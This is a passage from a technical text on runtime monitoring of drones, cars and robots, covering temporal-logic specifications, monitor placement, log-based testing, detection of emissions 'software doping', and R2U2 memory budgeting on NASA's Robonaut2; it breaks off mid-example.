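- For F[a,b] φ, ρ is the maximum of ρ(φ) over steps a to b.

"And" and "always" take the minimum because one failure is enough to make them false. "Or" and "eventually" take the maximum because one success is enough to make them true. A positive result means the trace satisfies the formula, and a negative result means it doesn't.

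Suppose a delivery drone must hover within 2 metres of the release point for three consecutive samples, starting at one of the first four:

F[0,3] G[0,2] (2 − d ≥ 0)

Schirmer uses a formula of this shape for a drone that has to take up a position behind a ship before it lands on the deck. With made-up distances for the delivery drone, the calculation looks like this:

| Sample | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
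|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance d (m) | 5.0 | 3.0 | 1.5 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 2.6 |
| 2 − d | −3.0 | −1.0 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.8 | −0.6 |
| Minimum of this value and the next two | −3.0 | −1.0 | 0.5 | −0.6 | | |

The "always" part gives the minimum for each possible start, and the "eventually" part takes the largest of these. The margin is therefore 0.5 metres, which comes from the three samples starting at sample 2.

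This number also shows how much measurement error is acceptable. If every measured distance is off by less than 0.5 metres, the true margin must still be positive. A drone whose satellite receiver is off by 2 metres would need a much larger margin for the verdict to be trustworthy.

However, the margin depends on one sample, here the 1.5 metres at sample 2, and ignores how well the drone held its position at the other samples. If a rule combines distance with battery charge, the minimum compares metres with percentage points, so the margin also depends on how the engineers scale the two.

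### Averages, counts and geometry

Logical formulas leave a lot of work to whoever supplies their propositions. The proposition *rising* hides a comparison of three readings, and *inside* hides the geometry of the permitted area. A stream language brings these calculations into the specification. In RTLola, the best-documented example here, the system's signals are input streams, calculated values are output streams, and a trigger sends a message when its condition becomes true. A short specification for the delivery drone could look like this:

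```
input altitude: Float64   // metres
input x: Float64          // metres east of the depot
input y: Float64          // metres north of the depot

output readings @1Hz := altitude.aggregate(over: 1s, using: count)
output mean_alt @1Hz := altitude.aggregate(over: 3s, using: avg).defaults(to: 0.0)
output dist_sq := x * x + y * y

trigger readings < 9        "Altimeter too slow"
trigger mean_alt > 110.0    "Mean altitude close to limit"
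trigger dist_sq > 250000.0  "More than 500 m from depot"
```

Once a second, the monitor counts the altimeter readings from the past second and averages the altitudes from the past three seconds. It also computes the drone's squared distance from the depot whenever x and y arrive together. If only one arrives, RTLola skips this calculation. An engineer who wants a new result whenever either value arrives has to say so in the specification and state what to use for the missing one, such as its last value.

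Rules can also cover objects that nobody knew about before take-off. Schirmer shows how RTLola starts a new copy of a stream for each waypoint received during the flight, measures the time until the aircraft reaches the waypoint, and then closes the copy. Schirmer's list of properties for this technique includes new no-fly regions received in flight. Engineers must know in advance that such regions can appear, but not where or when.

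Schirmer compares three versions of a rule similar to the climb rule, with a one-second deadline. The MLTL version is a single line, but it relies on a proposition that another program must compute. The RTLola version takes three lines and includes that computation. The hand-written version takes about 40 lines of pseudocode, with a separate thread for the deadline, and contains an error that is easy to miss. At every reading, the program overwrites its record of whether the drone is rising, but it checks that record only when the second is over. A drone that climbed promptly and levelled off before then would set off a false alarm.

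### Comparing the languages

| Language | What it can express | How easy it is to read | Whether memory is bounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLTL | Order and deadlines for propositions that are true or false | Close to English, but the propositions need separate definitions | Yes, because every interval is finite |
| STL | Order and deadlines for numerical signals, with a margin | Clear for single operators, hard when intervals are nested | Yes, if every interval is finite and the sampling rate is fixed |
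| RTLola | Averages, counts, geometry and rules for objects that appear during the run | Like a short program | Yes, if engineers limit the number of simultaneous copies; a tool calculates the amount in advance |

RTLola keeps its memory use bounded by excluding some properties. *Monitoring Cyber-Physical Systems* (Schwenger, 2020) gives the example "every request must be granted within one second". Requests may arrive at any rate, so a monitor that stores the time of each one could run out of memory. Amara and colleagues note that bounded memory is enough if the permitted time starts at the moment of the request, as it does here. When one grant answers all open requests, the monitor has to remember only the oldest. If a grant had to come between one and three seconds after each request, the monitor would have to keep track of many more.

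RTLola's restriction makes its checks somewhat less precise. Schwenger points out that a count taken once a second can miss a burst of readings. Suppose an altimeter sends 3, 7, 7 and 3 readings in successive half-seconds. Each full second contains 10, as it should, but the middle two half-seconds together contain 14. This hardly matters when checking a sensor's health. Checking the motor rule only once a second would be unacceptable, so engineers should have the motor command itself trigger that check.

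Short formulas can be harder to read than they look. *STLSAT* (Zamponi, Lammel and colleagues, 2026) gives two requirements for an irrigation system. The first is that a strong flow of water must occur at some point between 10 and 40 steps after any given moment. The second is that after each strong flow, the water must drop to a trickle within 10 steps and stay there for 30 more. Both seem sensible, but no system can satisfy them together, because the low period lasts 31 samples and fills an entire window in which a strong flow must occur. The two requirements would be compatible if the low period were one step shorter.

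The same symbol can also have different meanings in different logics. For example, hover U[10,20] release can be written for a drone that should hover until it releases a parcel between steps 10 and 20. In MLTL, as Wang and colleagues define it, the drone needs to hover only from step 10. In STL, as Zamponi and colleagues define it, the drone must hover from step 0 up to and including the moment of release. A drone that drifts off at step 4 and returns by step 10 could satisfy the MLTL property but not the STL one.

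According to Schirmer, no current language covers every type of property. For example, a rule that there must always be an emergency landing site within a kilometre is easiest to write in a logic with operators for space as well as time. Most of the tools are academic, their operators still change, and few engineers are trained to use them. For the delivery drone, a sensible compromise would be to calculate *rising* and *inside* in RTLola and use them as propositions in a short temporal formula. People without training in logic could then check at least the definitions.

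### Specifying a whole task

A delivery consists of stages, and a rule that makes sense in one stage may be wrong in another. The drone should stay high on the way to the address but has to descend when it gets there. Robot programmers often organise such tasks as behaviour trees, which combine simple actions into sequences, alternatives and repetitions. Schirmer's temporal behaviour trees keep this structure but place a temporal formula at each end point, or leaf. The operators include:

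- **Sequence:** the trace can be cut into consecutive parts, each of which satisfies the next subtree.
- **Fallback:** at least one of several subtrees is eventually satisfied.
- **Parallel:** at least a given number of subtrees are satisfied by the same trace.
- **Timeout:** the subtree is satisfied within a time limit.
- **Repeat:** the trace can be cut into parts that each satisfy the same subtree.

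For a landing on a ship, the tree is a sequence: move into position behind the ship, stay there for a while, move above the touchdown point and descend. An engineer can add "avoid obstacles" in parallel with the whole tree without changing the stages. If a robot already runs on a behaviour tree, much of the specification already exists. The trees can also express properties that STL can't, such as "p is true at every second sample".

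For a finished log, a program can try every possible cut between stages and choose the one with the largest margin, so engineers can see which stage went wrong. During the flight, the monitor has to decide when one stage has ended and the next has begun, and Schirmer leaves the general problem open. Suppose a drone must first reach an address and then stay above 30 metres. It arrives, dips briefly to 20 metres and climbs again. A monitor that moves to the second stage on arrival reports a violation, but the flight complies because the definition of a sequence also allows a cut after the dip.

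Schirmer suggests two ways to simplify the task. The monitor can be greedy and move on as soon as a stage is satisfied, which allows errors like this one. Alternatively, the drone's controller can report which stage it is in. The monitor then doesn't have to infer the stage, but it relies on the system it is supposed to check. In the Oregon crashes, a monitor that accepted the false landings would have switched to the rules for a drone on the ground, which allow the motors to stop.

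## Placing the monitor on board or on a test bench

A monitor for the motor rule needs the motor command and readings from two independent ground sensors. Engineers can collect these signals inside the flight software, from the drone's wiring, by radio or from a log after landing. A monitor that runs on the flight computer stops working if that computer freezes.

### Where the monitor can run

The closest place for a monitor is inside the system's own software. Engineers insert code that reports each relevant event to a monitor on the same computer. According to Schirmer, the monitor can then read internal data such as processor load and free memory, it receives values quickly, and it shares a clock with the system, so the order of events is clear. But a failure can affect both the monitor and the system, and a monitor that uses too much memory could slow the flight software.

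A separate on-board unit avoids much of this. Daian, Manja and colleagues (2016) describe a prototype for cars, RV-ECU, that checks messages and software behaviour against safety specifications from the manufacturer and third parties, and can act to recover from a violation. The unit accepts new specifications after the car has been sold, so if a danger is discovered only in service, the manufacturer can add a rule without changing the rest of the car's software.

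A monitor that only listens is simpler still. In most cars, electronic parts broadcast messages over a shared line called a CAN bus, and a monitor can read them without sending anything. It has no access to data that the parts don't broadcast. If a drone's flight computer detects a landing internally and then sends the motors a stop command, the monitor receives the command but not the reason for it.

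A monitor can also read the trace ports of modern multi-core processors, which output a compressed record of the instructions executed. From this record, it can reconstruct the path a program took without any code being added to it. *Hardware-based Runtime Verification with Embedded Tracing Units and Stream Processing* (Convent, Hungerecker and colleagues, 2018) uses this method.

An off-board monitor may run at a ground station, on a test bench or on any computer that holds the logs. *Dynamic Assurance of Autonomous Systems through Ground Control Software* (Sljivo, Mavridou and colleagues, 2024) connects the ground control system to the assurance case, a broader form of the safety case. Many of the justifications in an assurance case depend on current conditions and performance, so they have to be re-evaluated during the mission. A ground station can do this well as long as the radio link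 holds.

| Place | Signals available | Delay | If the system fails | Effect on existing certification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the software | Nearly all, including internal values | Shortest | The monitor may fail too | Large, because certified code changes |
| Separate on-board unit | Whatever engineers connect, plus its own sensors | Short | It can continue if it has its own power | Moderate, and larger if the unit can intervene |
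| Passive bus listener | Bus messages only | Short, but it must wait for the next message | It continues, though messages may stop | Small, because existing code stays the same |
| Ground station | Whatever the radio carries | Depends on the link | It continues with the last data received | Small if the radio already sends the data |
| Log or test bench | Whatever the system recorded | Hours or days | No effect on the monitor | Little or none |

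The last column often decides where to place the monitor, because a regulator approves a particular version of a system, and a change to the code may oblige the manufacturer to produce part of the evidence again. *Towards Automotive Software Health Management SHM*, which presents a monitoring language developed for NASA, sets four constraints on a monitor for embedded systems: it must not alter the system's behaviour unless the system has violated a specification, make re-certification onerous, disturb timing, or use up the allowance for size, weight and power. On certification, slides by the language's developer, Galois (2011), advise against changing the source code.

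Inserting code into the flight software puts the first three constraints at risk. A bus listener meets them easily but cannot intervene. To keep the motors running after a false landing signal, the monitor would need a connection that lets it override the flight computer, and engineers would have to show that the override never acts at the wrong moment.

### A bolt-on monitor for a research vehicle

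Manufacturers buy many parts from suppliers that do not disclose the source code. The doctoral thesis *Runtime Monitoring for Safety-Critical Embedded Systems* (2015) develops a monitor for systems with such black-box parts. It provides a specification language, a procedure for mapping a vehicle's signals to a trace, checking algorithms with proofs of correctness, and a template for arguing that adding the monitor is safe. The thesis applies the monitor to logs from system tests and then replays recorded bus traffic at its original speed to show that a small embedded computer can keep up.

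Researchers also tried this bolt-on approach on an autonomous research vehicle. Their monitor, EgMon, turned the state of the vehicle's network into true-or-false propositions and checked them against temporal formulas with time limits. It was eager, meaning it looked for a violation as soon as the values allowed one. EgMon found violations of several safety requirements in logs from the vehicle's tests. The bus traffic therefore contained enough information to judge important parts of the vehicle's behaviour without any code added to its components. The evaluation used recorded logs, so it doesn't show what a driver or a fallback system could have done with the alarms.

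An outside listener is prone to false alarms because it has to piece together the vehicle's state from messages sent at different times. Suppose it checks that a car never brakes and accelerates at once, and the speed controller reports the throttle position every 20 milliseconds. The controller reports an open throttle at 95 ms. At 100 ms the car closes the throttle, brakes, and immediately sends a braking message. The next throttle report arrives at 115 ms, so for 15 ms the listener's data wrongly show the car braking and accelerating at once.

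Engineers can add a tolerance. With a step of 10 ms, the rule could become:

G (brake → F[0,3] ¬throttle)

The throttle report can now arrive up to 30 ms late. But the monitor will also miss a real overlap shorter than 30 ms, so engineers have to know how long an overlap the car can safely tolerate.

False alarms add up quickly on a busy network. According to *Automotive Intrusion Detection via Temporal Logic*, a detector that wrongly flags one message in 10,000 produces about 100 false alarms per million messages. A million messages take five to ten minutes, so that is a false alarm every three to six seconds. The paper's remedy is to write rules only for events that should practically never occur without an attack. Safety engineers can similarly reserve automatic responses for rules that a healthy vehicle never breaks, and log violations of the others.

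### What a bench is for after release

A test bench is a rig on which the real system, or its real controller, runs with simulated, replayed or prescribed inputs. It is useful both before release and once the system is in service. Schirmer offers the "hot take" that monitoring after the run currently has more impact on autonomous machines than monitoring during it. This is plausible, since a monitor that reads logs takes up no room on the aircraft and needs no approval to fly.

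The simplest use of a monitor is to check the fleet's logs against the specification, which makes every ordinary drive a test without anyone having to design one. *Post hoc Scenario based Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) identifies driving scenarios in recorded data and connects them to the requirements that apply in each. This revealed a previously unknown bug and a shortcoming within the system's intended operating conditions.

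A monitor that reads a long log also needs a way to continue after the first violation. A specification describes correct behaviour, so it doesn't define what should happen after an error. Drabek, Weiss and Bauer, in *Resumption of Runtime Verification Monitors*, warn that test coverage will be needlessly low if the monitor does not resume properly. For example, a drone might be required to visit waypoints A, B and C in order but skip B. A monitor that stops there leaves the rest of the flight unchecked, while one that keeps waiting for B may report every later waypoint as another error.

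Engineers can also use the bench to reproduce a fault. After the Oregon crashes, they could feed the recorded sensor readings to the same software version and see whether it registers a false landing again. If it does, they can replace one input at a time until the false landing disappears. This works only if the drone recorded the relevant readings with reliable timestamps. *Runtime Verification and Field-based Testing for ROS-based Robotic Systems* (Caldas, Piñera García and colleagues, 2024) cites a robot developer who said that clocks synchronised over a network occasionally jump by a large amount. If a drone's clock jumped forward two seconds just after a climb command, the monitor would report the climb as overdue after one real second.

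The third use is to check software updates. Before releasing the update that led to the false altitude indication, engineers could have run it on stored flights with the motor rule switched on. This would have revealed the fault only if those flights contained the kind of readings that triggered it. If the old version satisfies the rule on a given log and the new one doesn't, the update is the likely cause. Because the bench and the aircraft use the same property, engineers can compare their verdicts directly.

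Replay also becomes unreliable when the updated software steers the drone differently from the old software. If the old software passed a crane on the right and the updated version turns left, the recorded camera images show a place where the drone no longer is. Replay is therefore well suited to parts that only interpret sensor data, such as altitude estimation. To test a route planner, engineers need a simulator that computes new inputs from the drone's own actions. Caldas and colleagues likewise argue that a robot's software and surroundings influence each other, so engineers cannot assess either in isolation. A simulator restores this interaction, but it also reintroduces the assumptions of whoever modelled the surroundings.

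### Finding and repairing the failed stage of a landing

A verdict of "violated" on a ten-minute log gives a developer little to work with. Schirmer's trace segmentation, which cuts the log between the stages of a temporal behaviour tree, narrows it down. For a sequence of two stages, T₁ followed by T₂, the program calculates:

ρ(T₁ then T₂) = max over u of min(ρ(T₁ on samples 0 to u), ρ(T₂ on the remaining samples))

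Here ρ is the margin introduced earlier, and u is the last sample of the first stage. The worse of the two stages determines how good each cut is.

Suppose a drone must first come within 2 metres of its position behind the ship. It must then stay within 3 metres until the end of the log, for at least three samples. With made-up numbers, the distances are:

| Sample | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
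| Distance from position (m) | 6.0 | 5.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 2.5 |

Three cuts leave enough samples for the second stage:

| First stage ends at sample | Margin for arriving (m) | Margin for staying (m) | Smaller of the two (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4.0 | −2.0 | −4.0 |
| 1 | −3.0 | −1.0 | −3.0 |
| 2 | 1.0 | −1.0 | −1.0 |

The best cut comes after sample 2. Cutting there shows that the drone arrived with a metre to spare and then drifted a metre too far away. The developer can therefore look at how the drone holds its position rather than how it approaches.

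Schirmer applied the method to a drone that could land by any of four manoeuvres, each with several stages. In a 45-degree landing, the program found all four stages in the log, from the approach behind the ship to the descent. It can also look for other ways to divide the log that differ from the best one by a chosen amount, to show, for example, whether the drone could have started towards the deck earlier. In a second study, people flew a simulated drone on a desktop computer, and segmentation revealed patterns in their flying that had not appeared in an analysis of the whole trace.

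In the worst case, the time needed for the exact calculation grows with the cube of the number of samples, so a log ten times as long could take a thousand times as long to analyse. Schirmer offers two shortcuts. Lazy evaluation stops searching once it has established whether the margin is positive, so the margin it reports may be inaccurate, although the verdict is correct. Subsampling keeps one sample from each block of equal length in which no proposition changes between true and false.

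If the shortened log satisfies the specification, so does the full log, provided the time limits in the specification are multiples of the block length. However, the full log can satisfy the specification when the shortened one does not. For example, a task might have two stages, each of which needs at least one sample with the drone over the deck. If the full log has two such samples in a row, one for each stage, and the shortened log keeps only one, the task appears to have failed. A developer can accept a pass from the shortened log but should check a failure against the full one.

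Trace repair searches for the smallest change to the log that would satisfy the specification. In the example, the program might move the drone from 4 metres to 3 metres at sample 4. Because a real drone needs time to accelerate, the neighbouring positions may have to change as well. Schirmer expresses the task as a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Whole numbers can represent choices, such as which branch of the tree the drone follows.

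These problems become very hard to solve for long logs, so Schirmer developed two strategies. One repairs the log incrementally, and the other works towards landmarks, which are conditions sufficient to satisfy the specification. The repaired log gives the developer a concrete flight to aim for, but it doesn't identify the cause of the violation, which could have been a gust, a slow controller or a poor estimate of the ship's position.

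### What a laboratory cycle missed in diesel cars

Bench results are useful only if the system behaves on the bench as it does in service. This condition can fail badly, as it did in the diesel emissions scandal. The cars were not autonomous systems, and ordinary software controlled their automated exhaust cleaning, but the case is relevant because regulators relied on bench tests.

A new car model must pass an emissions test before it can enter the European market. The car stands on a chassis dynamometer, a set of rollers that simulates the road, and follows a prescribed speed profile. When the emissions scandal broke, the European Union used a single profile. Biewer, Baum and colleagues (2023) explain that this made it trivial for engineers to write software that recognised the test and switched off the exhaust cleaning under other conditions. Over more than ten years, manufacturers put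 such illegal software into millions of cars. The researchers use the term "software doping" for hidden functions that work against the user's interest. Because the cars complied in the laboratory, better instruments there would not have exposed the software.

To detect doping, Biewer, Baum and colleagues compare runs with each other. They start from an agreed standard input i, such as the official speed profile, and the output o that the car produces for it. They then drive a slightly different profile i′ and record its output o′. If the program always gives the same output for the same input, it is *robustly clean* when the following holds at every step k:

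if d(i[j], i′[j]) ≤ κᵢ for all j ≤ k, then d(o[k], o′[k]) ≤ κₒ

The function d measures the distance between two values, and the constants κᵢ and κₒ set how far the inputs and outputs may differ. Suppose the contract between manufacturer and buyer allows a difference of 5 km/h in speed and 40 mg/km in nitrogen oxides (NOₓ). A car emits 70 mg/km on the official profile and 200 mg/km on a drive that stays within 5 km/h of it. The difference of 130 mg/km exceeds the 40 mg/km allowed, so the software is not clean.

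Unlike the climb and area rules, this property relates two traces, so a monitor needs a stored reference run as well as data from the current drive to check it. The definition applies only while the speed stays close enough to the profile, so it does not cover a car in fast motorway traffic.

Regulators responded with the Real Driving Emissions test, which takes place on public roads. An official test requires a calibrated measuring system that attaches to the exhaust pipe and costs around €250,000. *RTLola on Board* (Biewer, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2021) presents a much cheaper alternative, an Android app called LolaDrives. The driver plugs an adapter costing about €10 into the car's diagnostic port, and the adapter sends sensor readings to the phone. An RTLola monitor on the phone combines these readings with the phone's position to check whether the drive counts as a valid test and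 whether the emissions stay below the limit.

The first check takes most of the rules. A valid drive lasts 90 to 120 minutes, at an outside temperature between 0 and 30 °C, and includes prescribed shares of urban, rural and motorway driving. The average speed in town must be between 15 and 40 km/h. There are also limits on how aggressively the driver may accelerate. For the rural part, the monitor multiplies speed by acceleration at each reading and finds the value that 95% of the results do not exceed. This value must be at most

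0.136 × average speed + 14.44

with the average speed in km/h and the result in m²/s³. At an average of 70 km/h, the limit is 23.96. A driver travelling at exactly that speed would reach it with an acceleration of about 1.2 m/s².

During the drive, the app shows which conditions still need attention. Some failures are final, such as exceeding 160 km/h. Between minutes 90 and 120, the driver may end the test at any time, so the app reports the result as if the drive ended now. The verdict can therefore change repeatedly during this period.

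The researchers drove a rented Audi A6 diesel hybrid twice. Its NOₓ limit was 80 mg/km in the laboratory and 168 mg/km on the road.

| Part of the route | NOₓ on drive 1 (mg/km) | NOₓ on drive 2 (mg/km) |
|---|---|---|
| Urban | 137 | 102 |
| Rural | 305 | 90 |
| Motorway | 241 | 105 |
| Whole drive | 214 | 99 |

The first drive was a valid test, and the car exceeded the road limit by 27%. On the second, it stayed well below the limit, but the driving was slightly too aggressive for the test to count. Two drives are too few to explain the difference, but they show how much the result for one car can vary, and why a single run on a bench or a road is weak evidence about the next.

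Biewer, Finkbeiner and colleagues treat their results only as indications, because the app's readings come from the car's own sensors, which are uncalibrated and have unknown precision. A motor rule that relies on the flight computer's altitude has the same weakness. A manufacturer prepared to manipulate the exhaust cleaning might also manipulate the readings at the diagnostic port, but the expensive equipment at the exhaust pipe doesn't depend on those readings.

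Bench tests can give misleading results even when nobody cheats. For example, a drone's obstacle detector may work well on simulated images but poorly in low winter sun. Such differences are a reason to continue testing the system where it will operate.

### Taking tests into the field

Field-based testing uses information from real operation. Caldas and colleagues, who study robots, distinguish three forms. In-house tests use field data in the development environment. Offline field tests take place in the real surroundings but on a separate copy of the system. Online field tests use the operational robot itself, so they are the most realistic but also the most likely to disrupt its work or endanger people.

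Their paper gives 20 guidelines for robots built with the Robot Operating System (ROS), a widely used software framework. A ROS robot runs many small programs, called nodes, that exchange messages through named channels. A monitor can subscribe to these channels, much as it would listen to a bus. Engineers can also place it between two nodes, so that every message between them passes through it. The monitor can then block dangerous messages, but it delays the harmless ones.

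Eight of the guidelines are for developers and twelve are for quality assurance teams. Developers should, for example, provide a standard way to log and filter data, since testers may not have access to the source code or know which events matter. They should also give each node a single responsibility, so that testers can isolate it more easily. Quality assurance teams should record exploratory field tests for replay and analyse failed tests afterwards. Testers need enough logged data to work out what happened, but logging too much can slow the robot or expose private data.

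To write the guidelines, the researchers searched the literature, narrowed 262 results to 27 relevant studies, and looked for working examples in 1,088 software repositories. They then sent 1,032 emails and posted in a ROS forum to ask practitioners and researchers for their opinion. The 55 who answered, 33 as developers and 22 from quality assurance, rated each guideline for usefulness, clarity and applicability to robots they had worked on. Most ratings were favourable. For three guidelines, the responses did not confirm applicability:

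- identifying security and privacy constraints
- automating the generation of tests and monitors
- building models of the robot or its surroundings for use at run time

Some respondents explained their doubts in comments. One, who was developing a robot to find cracks in tunnels, said that a sufficiently detailed tunnel model ran at less than 0.3 times real speed, even on a very good computer. Others said that small projects could not justify the work. Respondents also objected to building fault injection, the deliberate triggering of errors, into safety-critical code, and one said that certification bodies would never approve it. Another thought that writing formal properties was a job for senior developers and beyond most quality assurance teams.

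The survey measured what a small, self-selected group thinks of the advice. Nobody has yet compared robots whose developers followed the guidelines with those whose developers did not. Kempa observes in *Embedding runtime verification post-deployment for real-time health management of safety-critical systems* (2019) that monitoring techniques have been slow to appear in practice, although industry and academia have repeatedly called for them.

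Caldas and colleagues advise teams to measure how fast the robot does its normal work before they choose a monitor, and to compare this with how fast it has to be. The difference is the time available for monitoring. If a robot already needs almost all the time it has to plan its next movement, there is no room for a monitor on the same computer.

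## Fitting an on-board monitor into limited memory, time and hardware

A monitor aboard a drone needs memory to keep track of pending verdicts and processor time to update them at every sample. Running the monitor on its own chip stops it from competing with the flight software for processor time, but the chip takes up space and draws power from the same battery. Collecting the input data may also add traffic to the drone's data bus.

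Average figures are a poor guide to the resources a monitor needs. A monitor that usually needs 2 kilobytes and occasionally 20 may run out of memory, perhaps when many commands arrive in quick succession. Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2020), in *RTLola Cleared for Take-Off*, therefore want engineers to know the monitor's peak use of energy, time and memory before the flight, so that they can rule out running out of memory or a sudden drop in voltage.

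### Calculating the memory for open verdicts

For formulas in MLTL, the temporal logic with finite intervals, engineers can calculate the peak memory from the formula alone. R2U2, a monitoring tool from researchers at Iowa State University and NASA's Ames Research Center, works this way. The name stands for "Realizable, Responsive, Unobtrusive Unit". R2U2 splits a formula into a tree of small observers, one for each operator, and each observer passes its results up to the next. The climb rule for a single command, climb → F[0,30] rising, has the same meaning as:

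¬climb ∨ F[0,30] rising

The left side, "no climb commanded", is known at once, but the right side may take 30 steps. If the flight computer has commanded a climb, the monitor must store that command while the "or" observer waits for the right side.

Kempa, Zhang and colleagues, in *Embedding Online Runtime Verification for Fault Disambiguation on Robonaut2*, give rules for how long each part can take. The delay is the number of steps between the arrival of a sample and the verdict about that sample. With b for the best case and w for the worst, the rules are:

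| Part of the formula | Best-case delay | Worst-case delay |
|---|---|---|
| A proposition, such as climb | 0 | 0 |
| ¬φ | b(φ) | w(φ) |
| φ ∧ ψ or φ ∨ ψ | min(b(φ), b(ψ)) | max(w(φ), w(ψ)) |
| G[l,u] φ or F[l,u] φ | b(φ) + l | w(φ) + u |
| φ U[l,u] ψ | min(b(φ), b(ψ)) + l | max(w(φ), w(ψ)) + u |

Each observer writes its results to a queue, where they stay until the observer above has used them. Parts joined by the same operator are siblings, and the queue of each part needs this many slots:

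max(largest worst-case delay among its siblings − own best-case delay, 0) + 1

For the climb rule at 10 samples a second, this gives:

| Part | Best-case delay | Worst-case delay | Slots |
|---|---|---|---|
| climb | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| ¬climb | 0 | 0 | max(30 − 0, 0) + 1 = 31 |
| rising | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| F[0,30] rising | 0 | 30 | max(0 − 0, 0) + 1 = 1 |
| The whole rule | 0 | 30 | 1 |

Almost all the memory goes to the part that is easiest to evaluate, because its results must be stored until the slow part's results are ready. The subtraction in the formula reduces the queue size for a part that is itself slow. If the left side took at least 20 steps to settle, its queue would need only 11 slots.

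Each slot holds a one-bit verdict and a time stamp. With 16-bit stamps, a slot takes 17 bits and the 31 slots take 527 bits. If the engineers sample the same drone 1,000 times a second, three seconds become 3,000 steps and the queue needs 3,001 slots, or about 51,000 bits. That is only 6.4 kilobytes, but a small chip may not have it to spare. A 16-bit stamp can number only 65,536 steps, which last 109 minutes at 10 samples a second and 66 seconds at 1,000. A longer flight would need wider stamps or some way of restarting the count.

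In practice the queue is rarely full, because R2U2 merges neighbouring results that have the same verdict. If the last entry is "false up to step 15" and the result for step 16 is also false, R2U2 changes the 15 to 16 and uses no new slot. A drone that receives one climb command a minute would need only a handful of slots. Only a command that switches on and off at every step would fill all 31, though a faulty flight computer might produce one. R2U2 always reserves all 31 slots, because overwriting an unread one could erase a climb command and make the monitor miss a violation.

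Until the first violation, a hand-written check would have to remember only the oldest unanswered command. The queues take more memory, but the method that uses them works for any MLTL formula without new code. The extra memory is often justified, given how easily an error got into Schirmer's hand-written version of a similar rule.

R2U2 can also use resources for reporting. It runs two observers for each formula about the future (Rozier and Schumann, 2017). One reports a verdict as soon as the data settle it. The other outputs "true", "false" or "maybe" at every step, so the rest of the system can distinguish a monitor that is waiting from one that has stopped working.

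### Robonaut2's knee

Robonaut2 is a humanoid robot that NASA sent to the International Space Station to work alongside astronauts. Its leg joints contain springs, and the robot limits the force it applies by measuring how far a spring has twisted. After the robot entered service, position sensors in the joints occasionally started up with an error of about 2.1 radians, or 120 degrees. This error produced the same reading as a dangerously large force, so the robot froze in the middle of its task. It remained stuck in a confined space until an operator in Houston had worked out the cause.

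Freezing is sensible if the force is real but a nuisance if a sensor is wrong. A monitor could distinguish these cases by how the readings change over time, but NASA was not going to launch new hardware to run one. The monitor had to share a chip beside the knee that already ran the joint controller. This chip was a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), whose circuits engineers can configure after manufacture. FPGAs build their logic from small lookup tables and usually have separate blocks of memory.

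All the joint's sensor signals already passed through the FPGA, so a monitor there needed few extra messages on the control bus, and the certified code on the neighbouring microcontroller could stay as it was. But the monitor had to fit into the space the controller left free, without slowing the controller down. Operators also had to be able to change its rules remotely.

R2U2 was the best candidate Kempa and colleagues could find, because it already ran on FPGAs and could load new formulas without a new circuit. Even the configuration that used the fewest resources did not fit, so they redesigned the observers around a different queue, a ring of slots with one writer and any number of readers. Each reader tracks its own position in the ring, so several rules can use one stored result. They also replaced two versions of the "always" observer with a single one.

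The new version fitted, with little room to spare. The share of lookup tables in use rose from 51.2% to 79.81%, and the number of memory blocks rose from 2 to 27 out of 32. Memory was the tighter limit because R2U2 stores its formulas there as instructions, which lets operators replace them. Kempa and colleagues describe the extra memory use as a trade-off for reconfigurability.

They also set a maximum queue depth of 20 slots. The drone's climb rule would exceed that limit at 10 samples a second. But at 6 samples a second, three seconds would be 18 steps, and the longest queue would fit because it would need only 19 slots.

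### The first specification meets a real fault

The researchers wrote their first specification from a plain-language description by NASA's experts while waiting for a recording of the fault. Each joint has two absolute position sensors and an encoder, which measures the motor's rotation. The specification treated their readings as three votes. If the two position sensors differed by more than 1 radian, it identified as faulty the one that differed from the encoder by more than 0.01 radians. The condition had to persist for at least three time steps, to avoid false alarms.

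Then a Robonaut2 on the ground developed the same fault, and the researchers ran their monitor on the recording. At 43 seconds the reading from one of the two position sensors jumped, and the monitor correctly detected that they differed. But the encoder reading also jumped, to an impossible 998 radians, so it no longer agreed with either position sensor and the vote could not identify the faulty one. The researchers had assumed, without noticing, that the encoder would hold its value during a fault.

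Their second specification used the encoder's jump as a sign of the fault. It divided each position sensor's range into six regions of about 1 radian, roughly half the size of the error, so that a sensor with the fault was bound to leave its region. For each region n, the rule was:

(in region n ∧ encoder plausible) ∧ G[1,2] (outside region n ∧ encoder out of range) → sensor at fault

A sensor is faulty if it leaves its region at the moment the encoder reading becomes impossible, and both conditions last for two steps. A healthy joint may also move from one region to another, but its encoder reading stays plausible. The fault occurs only when the robot activates a parked joint, so ordinary movement should not cause false alarms.

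Six regions and two sensors require twelve formulas, which made the specification much larger:

| | First specification | Second specification |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions, each formula separate | 17 | 154 |
| Instructions, repeated parts shared | 14 | 100 |
| Queues, repeated parts shared | 11 | 86 |
| Queue slots, repeated parts shared | 26 | 142 |
| Deepest queue | 4 slots | 3 slots |

The deepest queue actually became shorter, because the second specification looks only two steps ahead. The extra cost came from the number of parts.

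When the researchers replayed recorded faults through real robot hardware, the monitor caught them and raised no false alarms during normal operation. The same recordings had probably guided the revision and, if so, the test provides little evidence that the monitor would catch a slightly different fault. It does show that the monitor worked within the space left on the chip.

The specification's growth from 14 instructions to 100, with repeated parts shared in both, may be the most useful result in this case for anyone planning a monitor for unfamiliar conditions. Experts who knew the robot well had described the fault but got an important detail wrong. Engineers who had reserved only enough memory for the first specification would have had no room for the one that worked.

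### Sharing repeated parts

Sharing cut the number of instructions in Robonaut2's monitor by about a third, because many formulas contained the same expressions about the encoder. Kempa and colleagues also tried the technique on 10,000 randomly generated MLTL formulas. The number of observers fell by 27%, from 788,095 to 574,822, and only 30 formulas showed no improvement. Total queue space fell by just 4.3%. Sharing therefore saves far more computing than memory, at least on random formulas. Specifications that people write tend to repeat expressions more, so they may benefit more.

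The same idea works across a whole set of rules. Demir and Ulus (2026), in *Multi-Property Temporal Logic Monitoring*, observe that systems often have to satisfy dozens or hundreds of properties, while existing tools tend to run a separate monitor for each. Their tool, LoomRV, handles formulas about the past and merges equal parts into one graph. Take two rules for a drone:

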